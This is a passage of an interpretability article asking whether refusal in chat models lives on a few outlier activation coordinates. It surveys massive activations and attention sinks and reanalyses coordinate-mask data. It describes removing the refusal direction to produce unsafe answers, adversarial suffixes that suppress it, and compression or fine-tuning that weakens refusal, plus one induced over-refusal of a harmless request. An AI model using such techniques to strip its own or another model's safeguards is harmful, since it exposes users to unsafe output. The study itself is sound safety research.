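# Do safety behaviours in language models depend on a few outlier activation dimensions?

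## Refusal, activation coordinates and the three claims to be tested

Large language models compute long lists of numbers, called activations, for each piece of text they process. Developers train the chat versions of these models to refuse harmful requests, and researchers have studied the internal workings of refusal more closely than those of any other safety behaviour. A few positions in the list hold values far larger than the rest, and in many chat models, researchers can cause or suppress refusal by changing the activations along one fixed direction. These two findings raise the question of how refusal is stored.

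The two findings may or may not be related. Refusal could be encoded in a few positions of the list, the same ones that hold the extreme values. It could also be encoded elsewhere and still be impaired when something disturbs the extreme values. This matters because engineers routinely compress and retrain models after safety training. Nearly all the direct evidence concerns refusal in open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that outsiders can inspect the activations. We mostly don't know how far this evidence applies to closed models or to other safety behaviours, such as honesty.

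### The residual stream, its coordinates and its directions

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector of d numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron), which works on each token separately. Neither block replaces the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result:

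x̃ = x + Attn(x), then x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this running sum, the residual stream, as a communication channel that every layer reads from and writes to. Whatever one layer adds stays there until another cancels it. Its width d ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

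A coordinate is one numbered entry of this vector, as the model stores it. Coordinate 200 is the same slot at every token and in every layer. A neuron is one entry of the hidden layer inside an MLP block. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has coordinates, and each neuron can write to all the coordinates. Finding that a few neurons are important for refusal therefore does not show how many coordinates refusal uses.

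A direction is any vector of length 1 in the same space. For example, when d = 4, e = (1, 0, 0, 0) and u = (½, ½, ½, ½) are both directions. Each is one-dimensional because it defines a single line, and one number gives an activation's position along that line. For the activation x = (3, 1, −1, 5), this number is 3 along e and ½·3 + ½·1 − ½·1 + ½·5 = 4 along u. Removing the part of x along e gives (0, 1, −1, 5), which changes one entry. Removing the part along u gives (1, −1, −3, 3), which changes all four entries, although it also removes only one dimension.

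In theory, directions like u should be the normal case. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, and rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. Nothing in the architecture then favours the axes along which the model happens to store its numbers. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, draw the consequence that a feature should spread over many coordinates, with something like 1/√d of its magnitude on each. Real models break this expectation. Some coordinates reach values up to twenty times larger than any other, and the literature describes them, according to how they behave, as massive activations, outlier features or rogue dimensions. "Outlier coordinate" covers all three where the difference does not matter. (*When Safety Becomes An Outlier*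 (2026) uses the word in an unrelated sense: refusal is there an outlier among the things a model learns to write, because a wide range of prompts leads to nearly the same short reply.)

So coordinates can be special after all, and it makes sense to ask whether refusal lies on the special ones.

### The refusal direction

The idea that refusal has a direction at all goes back mainly to Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream. For a chosen layer and token, the refusal direction is a difference of two averages:

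r = (mean of x over harmful prompts) − (mean of x over harmless prompts)

The vector r has d entries, one per coordinate, and each entry is the difference in that coordinate's average between the two kinds of prompt. The length of r is the distance between the two average vectors. Dividing r by its length gives a direction in the strict sense, a vector of length 1.

Chat software wraps a user's message in a template of fixed markers, a few of which come between the message and the reply. The last of these is the decision token, where the model has processed the whole request but has not started its reply. Arditi and colleagues tried vectors from all the template tokens after the message, at many layers, and kept the one that had the strongest effect on refusal while changing little on harmless prompts. In 9 of their 13 models, that vector came from the decision token.

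Those 13 models belonged to five open families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3) and ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Unmodified, they refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests. When the researchers removed the component along r from the residual stream, refusal rates fell and the models produced unsafe answers. When they instead added r to the activations on 100 harmless requests, the models refused these too. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous. Together, the two results support the claim that the direction causes refusal and is not merely correlated with it.

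A smaller observation, on Qwen 1.8B alone, also supports this. An adversarial suffix is odd-looking text that makes a model comply with a harmful request when added to the end of it. Arditi and colleagues examined one such suffix and found that it reduced the component along r to about the level seen on harmless prompts, while random text of the same length left the component high.

They call their study "more of an existence proof" than a careful account of how best to find the direction, and they leave open whether it represents refusal or something else, such as harm or danger. Later work finds more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for eleven kinds of refusal, and *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) finds cones of refusal directions with up to five dimensions.

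None of this establishes how many coordinates the refusal direction involves. "A single direction" means that one number per activation, its position along r, is enough to control refusal. The direction could look like either e or u in the example above, and removing it would suppress refusal equally well. If we rotated the residual stream and all the matrices around it, the experiments of Arditi and colleagues would give exactly the same results, but the entries of r would change completely. We therefore have to inspect those entries to tell the two cases apart.

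### Counting the coordinates that a direction uses

That look needs a measure. Simply counting the nonzero entries would be useless, since practically every entry of a measured r differs from zero by some small amount. The effective coordinate count weighs entries by size:

N(r) = (Σ rᵢ²)² / Σ rᵢ⁴

If k entries have the same magnitude a and the rest are zero, the numerator is (k·a²)² and the denominator is k·a⁴, so N = k. N is therefore 1 when only one coordinate is nonzero, and d when all d entries have the same magnitude. Uneven vectors give values in between, and large entries have the most influence. For example, (3, 1, 1, 1) gives 144/84, or about 1.7, even though all four entries are nonzero.

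Physicists have long used the reciprocal of this quantity, the inverse participation ratio, to distinguish vectors concentrated on a few sites from those spread over many. *A Random Matrix Approach to Cross-Correlations in Financial Data* (Plerou, Gopikrishnan and colleagues, 2001) applied it to the price movements of 1,000 US stocks. The strongest common pattern had about 600 effective participants, which is consistent with a movement of the whole market.

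For refusal, the baseline is the effective count N of a direction that favours no coordinate. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah generate such a direction by drawing d independent numbers from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution and rescaling the result to length 1. The average fourth power of a Gaussian with variance σ² is 3σ⁴, so the numerator of N is about (d·σ²)², the denominator is about 3d·σ⁴, and N is about d/3. *Random matrix analysis of localization properties of Gene co-expression network* (Jalan, Solymosi and colleagues, 2010) gives the same result as a reciprocal, 3/d for a vector with d components. In a model with d = 4,096, a random direction therefore has an effective count of about 1,365.

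Chance alone produces a direction that "uses only a third of the coordinates" by this measure. Chance also produces apparent concentration under another common measure, the share of coordinates needed to reach a given share of the squared length (the sum of all rᵢ²). In a large Gaussian random vector, the largest 12% of the coordinates hold half of the squared length, and the largest 55% hold 95%. The unevenness of a measured direction is meaningful only if it is clearly greater than this.

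The same ratio also turns up in the literature with something else inside it. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, computes it on the eigenvalues of the activation covariance, which measure how much the activations vary along each of a set of perpendicular directions, and gets about twenty-five effective dimensions for the middle of a small model with d = 768. This effective dimension counts directions. If all the activations of a model varied only along u, the effective dimension would be 1 and the effective coordinate count of u would be 4. ("Off-axis" in Oskin's title is also no statement about coordinates: the axis is the direction from which the model reads its next token.)

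### Three separate claims

The suspicion that safety depends on a few outlier coordinates contains three claims that people can easily run together. They need different evidence.

The concentration claim is that the refusal direction is basis-aligned, meaning that most of its squared length lies on a few coordinates. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues, 2026) states this most clearly, concluding that refusal occupies "a small number of near-axis-aligned dimensions". With d = 4,096, an effective coordinate count of 10 or 50 would support the claim, and a count near 1,365, as expected for a random Gaussian vector, would refute it. For values in between, a random vector is too weak a comparison, because real models' activations are far from Gaussian. The difference between average activations on cooking questions and legal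 questions might be just as uneven, in which case the unevenness would be a general property of the model's activations, with no particular connection to safety.

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) report a result that resembles concentration. Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations, or subtracting it, to change what the model does. In three open models, they set 85 to 96% of the entries of refusal steering vectors to zero and kept most of the effect, provided they chose the remaining entries by their estimated influence on the output. But zeroing up to about 40% of the entries at random also weakened the effect only slightly, which they interpret as a sign that the refusal signal is spread redundantly over many coordinates. A few coordinates can be enough to steer a model even when the vector's squared length is spread over many,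 because an entry's effect depends on both its size and how later layers use it.

The overlap claim is that the coordinates that carry refusal are outlier coordinates. The obvious test is to compare the largest entries of r with the coordinates that have extreme values. If each list has ten members out of 4,096, we would expect about 0.02 shared members by chance, so even one or two matches would stand out. But matches alone are weak evidence, because outlier coordinates can get large entries in r through their scale alone, whether or not any later layer uses the difference. A coordinate that averages 300 and shifts by 1% between harmful and harmless prompts adds 3 to r, while a coordinate that averages 1 would have to quadruple to add as much. The test could also miss an outlier coordinate that refusal depends on, since an extreme value that stays the same on all prompts cancels in the subtraction.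 Better support would come from an experiment in which changing only the shared coordinates shifts refusal more than an equal change to ordinary ones does. If r had the same effect on refusal without its entries at the outlier coordinates, that would be strong evidence against the claim.

Neither concentration nor overlap implies the other. Refusal might be confined to three coordinates of ordinary size. Or the ten largest entries of r might fall exactly on ten outlier coordinates and together hold 8% of the squared length, with the other 92% scattered at random over the remaining four thousand coordinates. The effective count would then still be around 790.

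The dependence claim is that disturbing outlier coordinates harms safety behaviour more than other behaviour, wherever safety is stored. It matters in practice because of two common engineering operations, quantization and fine-tuning. Quantization stores a model's numbers in fewer bits, for instance 4 instead of 16, by rounding each to the nearest of a small set of levels. Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Developers use it to train models to refuse, but Arditi and colleagues note that further fine-tuning can weaken refusal even when the new examples are harmless.

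An outlier can affect other coordinates through normalization and quantization. Before a block reads the residual stream, the model normalizes the vector, in many designs by dividing it by its root mean square. For (100, 1, 1, 1) the root mean square is about 50, so each small entry becomes 0.02. Setting the 100 to zero reduces the divisor to 0.87, and each small entry becomes 1.15, nearly sixty times as large as before. In quantization, an outlier widens the gaps between the levels that coordinates share. Sixteen evenly spaced levels covering the range from −1 to 70 are almost five apart, so every value between −1 and 1 rounds to the same level. Either effect could therefore eliminate refusal even if refusal lay entirely on ordinary coordinates.

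Either effect could also wipe out the model's other abilities, so a drop in refusal after a disturbance is not enough to establish dependence. The test also has to measure ordinary abilities, such as answering factual questions, and apply disturbances of the same size to ordinary coordinates. The claim is supported if refusal falls further than those abilities and only the outlier disturbance has this effect. It fails if refusal and ordinary abilities decline together, or if random errors of equal size do the same harm. Refusal and ordinary abilities could decline together even with refusal stored on a single outlier coordinate, if the model also needed that coordinate to write coherent sentences.

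## What outlier activations are and how they arise

Researchers have found extreme activation values in language models several times since 2021, each time with a different measure and mostly in different models. Later papers often treat rogue dimensions, outlier features and massive activations as the same phenomenon, but some of these values vary with the text, while others are nearly constant. This difference matters for refusal because only a value that varies can encode whether to refuse.

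### Rogue dimensions

In late layers, the vectors of unrelated words look almost identical by cosine similarity, the usual measure of how closely two vectors point the same way. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured how much each coordinate contributes to this similarity. The cosine of u and v is a sum with one term per coordinate, uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖·‖v‖). They averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of Wikipedia tokens in four models from 2018 and 2019 (GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet), each with 768 coordinates.

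If all coordinates contributed equally, each would supply 0.13% of the average similarity. In two late layers of XLNet, a single coordinate supplied over 99% of it, and in the last layer of GPT-2, three coordinates supplied 97%. Timkey and van Schijndel rank the coordinates by share and call the top few rogue, without setting a cut-off. These coordinates have averages far from zero and unusually high variance. One in XLNet's last layer averaged 180, while the others averaged about zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. Their values often depended on whether the token was a full stop or came first in the text.

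A coordinate could dominate the cosine without having much effect on the model's predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel set single coordinates to zero and compared the model's word predictions before and after. Removing the rogue coordinates from the last layer of GPT-2 or XLNet barely changed the predictions, but the effect was larger in BERT. This is a mild test because little computation remains after the last layer for the missing value to affect.

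### Outlier features

In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) removed coordinates from every layer at once and got a very different result. They worked mainly with BERT, a Google model that fills in masked words. Each BERT layer ends in a normalization step that multiplies every coordinate by a learned scale and adds a learned bias. They looked for coordinates whose scale and bias both lie at least three standard deviations from the layer's average in at least half of the layers. The base version of BERT has two such coordinates, 308 and 381.

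Setting the scale and bias to zero at both coordinates in all 12 layers changes just 48 of BERT's 110 million parameters, but it raised the model's prediction loss from 2.30 to 4.53. The same change raised the loss of RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT, from 1.99 to 7.85. Removing equally many random coordinates added only 0.01 to the loss in either model. Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues replicated the damage on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (2022). BERT's accuracy fell from 84.5% to 58.4%, but removing two random coordinates made no difference.

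Two findings from the BERT experiments are relevant to refusal. First, removing a coordinate harmed some abilities much more than others. Removing coordinate 308 lowered the score on a test of sentence similarity by 23 points and the score on a test of grammar by 2, while removing coordinate 381 lowered them by 4 and 22. A test of whether refusal depends on outlier dimensions therefore has to compare refusal with a wide range of other abilities. Second, when Kovaleva and colleagues removed both coordinates before fine-tuning the model on a task, it lost at most 2.9 points on any task, so it could learn to do the tasks nearly as well with the remaining coordinates.

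The term "outlier feature" is most closely associated with *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022). Dettmers and colleagues found these features while compressing larger models, and they define them by activations instead of weights. A coordinate counts as an outlier feature if its values reach a magnitude of 6.0 in at least 25% of the layers and at 6% or more of the tokens. They chose 6.0 because compression to 8 bits stopped harming the model once they kept all values of at least that magnitude at higher precision.

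By this definition, outlier features spread as models grow. Between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, the share of affected layers rose from 65% to 100% and the share of affected tokens from 35% to 75%. The increase looks sudden when plotted against the number of parameters, but smooth when plotted against perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, a text of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 outlier values, all in the same six coordinates. Setting the outlier features to zero raised perplexity by 600 to 1,000%, compared with 0.1% for seven random coordinates.

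### Massive activations

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a much rarer kind of outlier, the massive activation. This is a single number, at one coordinate and one token, whose magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. In one middle layer of Llama 2 7B, a short sentence produces about 40,000 activations, and at most four qualify. They are at coordinates 1415 and 2533, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. The largest is about 2,600, compared with a median of 0.2. In Llama 2 13B, they are at coordinates 2100 and 4743, on the first token only. Mixtral 8x7B also has them on commas and on words like "and" and "of".

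These values hardly change from text to text. Across 100 texts, the largest one in Llama 2 7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, and the largest in the 13B model averaged −1,278 with a standard deviation of 15. Sun and colleagues (2024) then overwrote the massive activations in the layer where they first appear, once with zero and once with their averages. Setting them to zero broke both models. Llama 2 7B's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.47 to infinity, and its average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests fell from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their averages left its perplexity at 5.47 and changed its accuracy by 0.01 points. Performance on these tests therefore depends on the massive activations being present, but not on their small variation between texts.

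The contrast between the two interventions affects how to interpret the other removal experiments, because Kovaleva et al. and Dettmers et al. only set outliers to zero. A collapse after zeroing shows that the model relies on a large value at the coordinate, but not that the coordinate carries information about the text.

Sun and colleagues (2024) also checked whether their coordinates with massive activations were outlier features by the thresholds of Dettmers and colleagues. None of them was, although Llama 2 7B has 10 outlier features and Llama 2 13B has 25. This is partly because the texts were 4,096 tokens long, so an outlier feature must be large at about 246 tokens or more, while a massive activation occupies one or two. The check also shows that the massive coordinates are not large at many other tokens. There is some overlap under a different definition, because coordinate 2100 of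 Llama 2 13B has an unusually large normalization weight, of the type that Kovaleva and colleagues looked for in BERT.

For refusal, the position of massive activations matters as much as their constancy. Chat models process text from left to right, so a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. Their templates typically open with a fixed marker. Any massive activation on that marker is the same for harmful and harmless requests, so it carries no information about which kind the model has received. It could still be necessary for refusal, as it is for everything else the model does.

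### Attention sinks

Massive activations affect the rest of the model mainly through attention. An attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token. It compares each token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, and turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one. It then uses these weights to compute a weighted sum of the tokens' values. Since the weights must add up to one, a head cannot ignore all the tokens when none are relevant.

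Many attention heads put most of their weight on one uninformative token, called an attention sink, which is usually the first token. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that the first token receives 89% of all attention on average in one early layer of Llama 3.2 1B. Sun and colleagues (2024) found that in Llama 2 7B the sinks are the tokens with massive activations, and that attention starts to concentrate on them in the layer after those activations appear. The sinks contribute almost the same vector for every later token and every text, so the model in effect adds a constant to the output of the attention block.

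In a related pattern, many of BERT's heads attend mainly to punctuation and the special markers around a text. This pattern vanished when Puccetti and colleagues removed the two outlier coordinates.

### How one layer creates a massive activation

Three papers from 2026 try to explain where the extreme values come from. The most detailed is *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026), which mostly examines Llama and Qwen models.

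The process begins with the first token, which can attend only to itself, so the attention block reduces to one fixed matrix multiplication. That matrix pushes almost any token towards a particular direction s. In seven models, over 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first, but they rarely did so later in the sequence. Full stops and line breaks also end up near s, because they attend mostly to themselves in the early layers.

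An early MLP block then amplifies whatever lies along s. In Llama-type models, this block computes

y = W_down · (SiLU(W_gate·h) ⊙ (W_up·h))

where h is the normalized input, the W's are learned matrices and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. If SiLU changes little, each output is a product of two quantities that are both proportional to the input, and it grows with the square of h. Sun and colleagues (2026) show that for a few output coordinates k this comes down to

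yₖ ≈ λₖ · (s·h)²

with a very large factor λₖ. All these coordinates respond to the same direction s. They therefore become extreme together and in fixed proportions, and only at tokens whose vectors lie close to s.

The extreme values persist in the residual stream because the middle layers add amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller at these coordinates. One or a few blocks near the end of the network then cancel them by adding the same values with the opposite sign.

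In between, every block normalizes the vector before using it, which makes the input nearly constant. In Llama 2 7B, two of the vector's 4,096 coordinates average 2,557 and −1,507, which gives a root mean square of about 46. Dividing by 46 turns these two values into 55 and −32 and a typical value of 0.2 into 0.004, so almost nothing remains of the vector's other contents. All tokens with massive activations therefore have nearly the same key in every text. A head becomes a sink head if its queries match this key better than they match the keys of ordinary tokens.

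### Where the accounts disagree

Mao and colleagues dispute the middle step, that SiLU changes little in the block that creates the massive activations. They compared SiLU's inputs and outputs at the first token in six models from four families, and found this roughly true only of Llama 2 7B. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the output vector was 16% as long as the input vector and pointed in a very different direction.

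Mao and colleagues propose a simpler trigger, a single coordinate of the block's input. In Llama 3.2 1B it is coordinate 894, where the first token had a value of 8.8 while all its other values were below 2. To test this, they fed the block random vectors. The output contained massive activations when the largest entry was at coordinate 894, but not when it was at coordinate 0 or 1742. They also prove that when one input coordinate is large enough, the output approaches a fixed vector multiplied by the square of that coordinate's value. For coordinate 894, the fixed vector is almost exactly one column of W_down, and most of that column's length comes from a few coordinates.

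The two explanations would agree if the direction s lay mostly along a single coordinate. Either way, Mao and colleagues have found a computation that depends on one coordinate of the residual stream, the kind of dependence refusal would have if the concentration claim were true.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, emphasize normalization more. In Qwen3 4B, massive activations appear in layer 7. There, the learned scales of the normalization step enlarge the first token's vector much more than other tokens' vectors, and the MLP block then amplifies it further. Mao and colleagues may be describing the same event, since a large learned scale can produce a large value at the trigger coordinate. However, Sun and colleagues (2026) found two such blocks in neighbouring layers of Qwen2.5 7B, so the title's "single layer" doesn't hold for every model.

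The larger disagreement is about attention sinks. Shi and colleagues argue that massive activations cause sinks. But they also report a sink in layer 7 itself, where attention runs before the MLP block creates the extreme values, and they attribute it to a direction already present in the residual stream. Sun and colleagues (2026) argue that sinks and massive activations occur together only because of common design choices in these models. To support this, they trained variants of a 7-billion-parameter Llama-style model from scratch, mostly on 100 billion tokens each. The sink ratio in the table measures how common attention sinks are.

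| Variant trained by Sun and colleagues (2026) | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard design | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization of each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Extra output normalization, with input normalization only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| A squashing function on each coordinate instead of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
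| A gate on each attention head, computed from the current activation | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Training only on predictions with at least 1,024 tokens of context | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

The squashing function nearly eliminates massive activations and makes sinks more common. Training only on long contexts makes sinks much rarer and massive activations ten times larger. So a model can learn either one without much of the other. In a trained model of the standard design, however, the sink does depend partly on the massive activations. When Mao and colleagues lowered the trigger coordinate of the first token in Llama 3.2 1B far enough, the massive activations disappeared and the share of attention on that token dropped from 89% to 46%. Shi and colleagues are therefore roughly right about the models people use, although about half of the sink remained in this test.

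Shi and colleagues also measured safety, which is rare in this literature. They took separately fine-tuned versions of Qwen3 4B and blanked out part of what attention receives from the first token, starting at the layer where massive activations emerge and choosing the coordinates with the largest normalization scales. Blanking 10 to 70% of the coordinates changed little or improved the results slightly. Blanking all of them cut the instruction-tuned version's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 54 to 28, close to guessing. The math-tuned version kept its score on grade-school problems. The safety-tuned version went from 3.2 to 3.0 on Sorry-Bench, a set of harmful requests where lower is safer.

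This does not suggest that refusal depends on the first token's extreme values more than other abilities do. The evidence is weak because the scores come from three different versions of the model, and because a model that produces gibberish also fulfils few harmful requests.

### Training models without outliers

The table also shows that language models don't need massive activations, since several variants have almost none and predict text as well as the standard design does. Sun and colleagues (2024) had found the same in GPT-2. They gave each attention head an extra learned key and value, independent of the text, to absorb attention that wasn't needed elsewhere. The retrained model performed as well as the original and developed no massive activations. Ordinary training settings also affect how large the activations get. When Sun and colleagues (2026) switched off weight decay, which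 steadily shrinks a model's parameters during training, the largest activation rose from 3,818 to 12,275.

This is limited evidence about safety for two reasons. The researchers tracked the largest values, so we don't know whether outlier features, as Dettmers and colleagues define them, also disappeared. The models were also base models that had not been trained to refuse anything. Training a model without outliers to refuse as reliably as a standard model would show that refusal doesn't need outlier coordinates in general. Refusal in existing models might still use them, just as fine-tuned BERT depends on coordinates that it could have learned to do without.

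### Why the extreme values lie on single coordinates

None of these accounts fully explains why the extreme values are on single coordinates. If the early MLP block had instead added a vector of length 3,000 along a direction spread evenly over all 4,096 coordinates, no entry would exceed 47. Normalization would still erase the rest of the token's vector, the key would still be constant, and heads could still use the token as a sink, all without any outlier coordinate.

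Rotating the residual stream and its matrices together leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, so the architecture gives no reason to prefer one arrangement over the other. Let R be any rotation, and let W be a matrix that reads from the stream. If we replace each vector x with Rx and W with WRᵀ, the block still receives WRᵀRx = Wx. Each matrix V that writes to the stream becomes RV, so its output is already rotated. Rotation preserves length, so it doesn't affect division by the root mean square, and the learned scales can be merged into the next matrix beforehand. (The older layer normalization also subtracts the average over all coordinates, which singles out one direction but no individual coordinate.) MLP neurons are different because a function like SiLU acts on each neuron separately and would give different results after a rotation. The design of an MLP block therefore gives its neurons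 a privileged basis, meaning that the individual axes are special, but the residual stream should not have one.

Something in training must therefore break the symmetry. In their 2023 study of privileged bases, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah tested whether the cause was layer normalization, the limited precision of computer arithmetic, or the Adam optimizer, the standard algorithm for adjusting a model's parameters. They confidently ruled out the first two and tentatively concluded that Adam was the cause.

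Adam keeps a running average m of each parameter's gradient and a running average v of its squared gradient, and changes the parameter in proportion to m/√v. Suppose the gradient for two parameters is constantly (1, 0). Adam then takes a step proportional to (1, 0), which has length 1. If we rotate the problem by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (0.71, 0.71). Adam scales each entry up to 1 and takes a step proportional to (1, 1), which has length 1.41. Plain gradient descent would take a step of the same length in both cases. Adam's step length therefore depends on how the problem is oriented relative to the axes, and over a long training run this can make individual coordinates special.

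Other researchers have since designed OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradients before applying Adam's scaling. Sun and colleagues (2026) mention it as a response to this explanation. Their own 7-billion-parameter runs can't settle whether the explanation is right, because all of them used a version of Adam. But their model with the squashing function had almost no massive activations, even though the function acts on each coordinate separately, so a design can single out coordinates without producing extreme values.

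If Adam causes the outliers, it affects everything a model learns, so we should expect the refusal direction to be somewhat uneven for that reason alone.

### What an outlier coordinate can encode

Outlier coordinates sometimes encode decisions that depend on the prompt, which they could not do if their values were the same for every prompt. In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) fine-tuned eight small models on five tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a film review is positive. They then kept only the coordinate with the highest variance and classified each text by whether that coordinate's value was above or below a threshold.

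In GPT-2, this single number classified 91.7% of the reviews correctly, against 91.8% for the full model. Using it alone lost 2.9% of the performance on average over all five tasks. The average loss was 16% in BERT and 19% in RoBERTa, which is substantial when guessing already gets about half of the answers right. Other outlier coordinates could do better in these models. On a task about matching questions to answers, using BERT's top coordinate lost 22% of the performance, while using the one with the fifth-highest variance lost 0.6%. In general, though, the more a coordinate varied, the better it separated the two answers.

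The apparent contradiction with massive activations comes mostly from how the terms are defined. Rudman and colleagues call a coordinate an outlier if its variance across texts is at least five times the average, so a coordinate that never changes cannot qualify, however large its value. Whether a coordinate is constant also depends on the token. It could hold a fixed value on the first token but vary across texts on the last, where a model like GPT-2 has seen the whole text.

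This makes the overlap claim more plausible than massive activations alone would. Refusal is also a decision between two options, and models learn it in later training. GPT-2's three strongest outlier coordinates were the same before and after fine-tuning, so training seems to have put the new information on coordinates that already stood out. But Rudman and colleagues used models with at most 410 million parameters, and each learned a single task. Their experiment also shows only that an observer can read the answer from one coordinate, not that the model relies on that coordinate. Many other coordinates may carry the same answer.

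Outlier values also vary with token frequency, which is unrelated to any task. Puccetti and colleagues found that in BERT and RoBERTa, the size of the value at an outlier coordinate correlates with how often the token occurred in the training data, much more strongly than at random coordinates. Without its outliers, BERT predicted common words too often and rare words not often enough. Puccetti and colleagues found no outliers in two transformers trained on protein sequences and audio, and suggest this is because those models have vocabularies of only 30 to 40 tokens. In newer models, massive activations seem to depend less on frequency than on position. Sun and colleagues (2026) report that the few tokens that do not produce them in first position are mainly rare characters, whose vectors hardly changed during training.

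Token frequency could confound a study of refusal. Harmful and harmless requests use different words, and if one set has rarer words, its average activations may differ at the outlier coordinates for that reason alone. Measuring at the decision token removes the most direct form of this problem, because that token is the same template marker after every request. But attention can still carry information about the earlier words to that token, so a large entry of r at an outlier coordinate could reflect the prompts' vocabulary rather than their harmfulness.

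## Measurements of which coordinates carry the refusal direction

A refusal direction in an open-weight model is a list of a few thousand numbers, so researchers can check whether a few of them account for most of its squared length. Siu and colleagues checked four models. Their figures are close to what a random direction would give, although they concluded that refusal is weighted towards particular coordinates.

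### The coordinate mask

Siu and colleagues studied Gemma 2 2B, Qwen3 4B, Phi-4-mini and Mistral Small 3.2 (24B). For each model, they computed r at the decision token in every layer and kept the layer where removing r suppressed refusal most. They measured this effect as the share of 512 harmful test prompts that the model answered harmfully, according to Llama Guard 3, Meta's classifier for unsafe text.

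They then ranked the entries of r by size and kept the fewest that together hold 95% of its squared length. This coordinate mask kept 51.0% of the coordinates in Gemma, 53.1% in Qwen and 54.3% in both Phi and Mistral. Removing r using only these coordinates still gave 97 to 101.5% of the full effect. When they also restricted the removal to a subset of the model's attention and MLP blocks, they got 86 to 99% of the full effect. The mask accounts for only two or three percentage points of the shortfall.

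Siu and colleagues interpret this as a sign of a privileged basis, in which some coordinate axes preferentially encode refusal and the others contribute almost nothing. They suggest that a few results exceed 100% because the small entries of r only add noise. But with 512 prompts, a difference of one or two points could easily be due to chance.

They also plotted the entries of r, which in all four models are roughly Gaussian around zero but with heavier tails. They count an entry as an outlier if it lies more than 2.5 interquartile ranges outside the middle half of the entries. Gemma has one positive outlier and Phi has one negative outlier. Qwen has eight outliers of mixed sign, and Mistral also has outliers of both signs. The coordinates where r has outliers need not be the ones where the activations are extreme.

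### What a random direction would need

Siu and colleagues do not compare their masks with a random Gaussian direction, so the calculation here does not come from their paper.

Suppose the entries of a direction are independent draws from a Gaussian with variance 1. The share of entries whose size exceeds a cut-off t is

p(t) = 2·(1 − Φ(t))

and these entries hold the following share of the squared length:

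s(t) = p(t) + 2t·φ(t)

Here φ(t) is the height of the bell curve at t, and Φ(t) is the probability of a draw below t. Rescaling the vector to length 1 changes neither s nor p. For s = 0.5, the cut-off is t = 1.538 and p is 0.124. For s = 0.95, the cut-off is t = 0.593 and p is 0.553, so the mask would keep 55.3% of a random direction's coordinates.

The table compares this with the measured directions. The 90% figures follow from the sizes of the coordinate sets in one of the paper's control experiments. These sets are the complements of the masks.

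| Direction | Coordinates holding 90% of the squared length | Coordinates holding 95% | Outlying entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random Gaussian | 44.5% | 55.3% | 0.1 to 0.3 expected |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 43.4% | 54.3% | 2 to 8 |
| Phi-4-mini | 43.4% | 54.3% | 1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 41.8% | 53.1% | 8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40.1% | 51.0% | 1 |

In vectors as long as these models' (2,304 to 5,120 entries), chance typically moves the 95% figure by about half a point. Phi and Mistral are therefore hard to tell apart from a random direction. Qwen and Gemma do differ from one, but only by two and four points. (One table in the paper lists Qwen's threshold as 97.5% instead of 95%. A random direction would need 64% of its coordinates for that, so Qwen's direction would be clearly more concentrated. The paper's results for the rotation control give 95% for the same set of coordinates, which makes a misprint likely.)

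The mask keeps about half of the coordinates because about half of the entries of almost any direction are small. It works because it keeps 95% of r's squared length. The cosine between a vector and its masked version is the square root of the share of squared length kept, which here is √0.95, or about 0.975.

### How much the largest entries could hold

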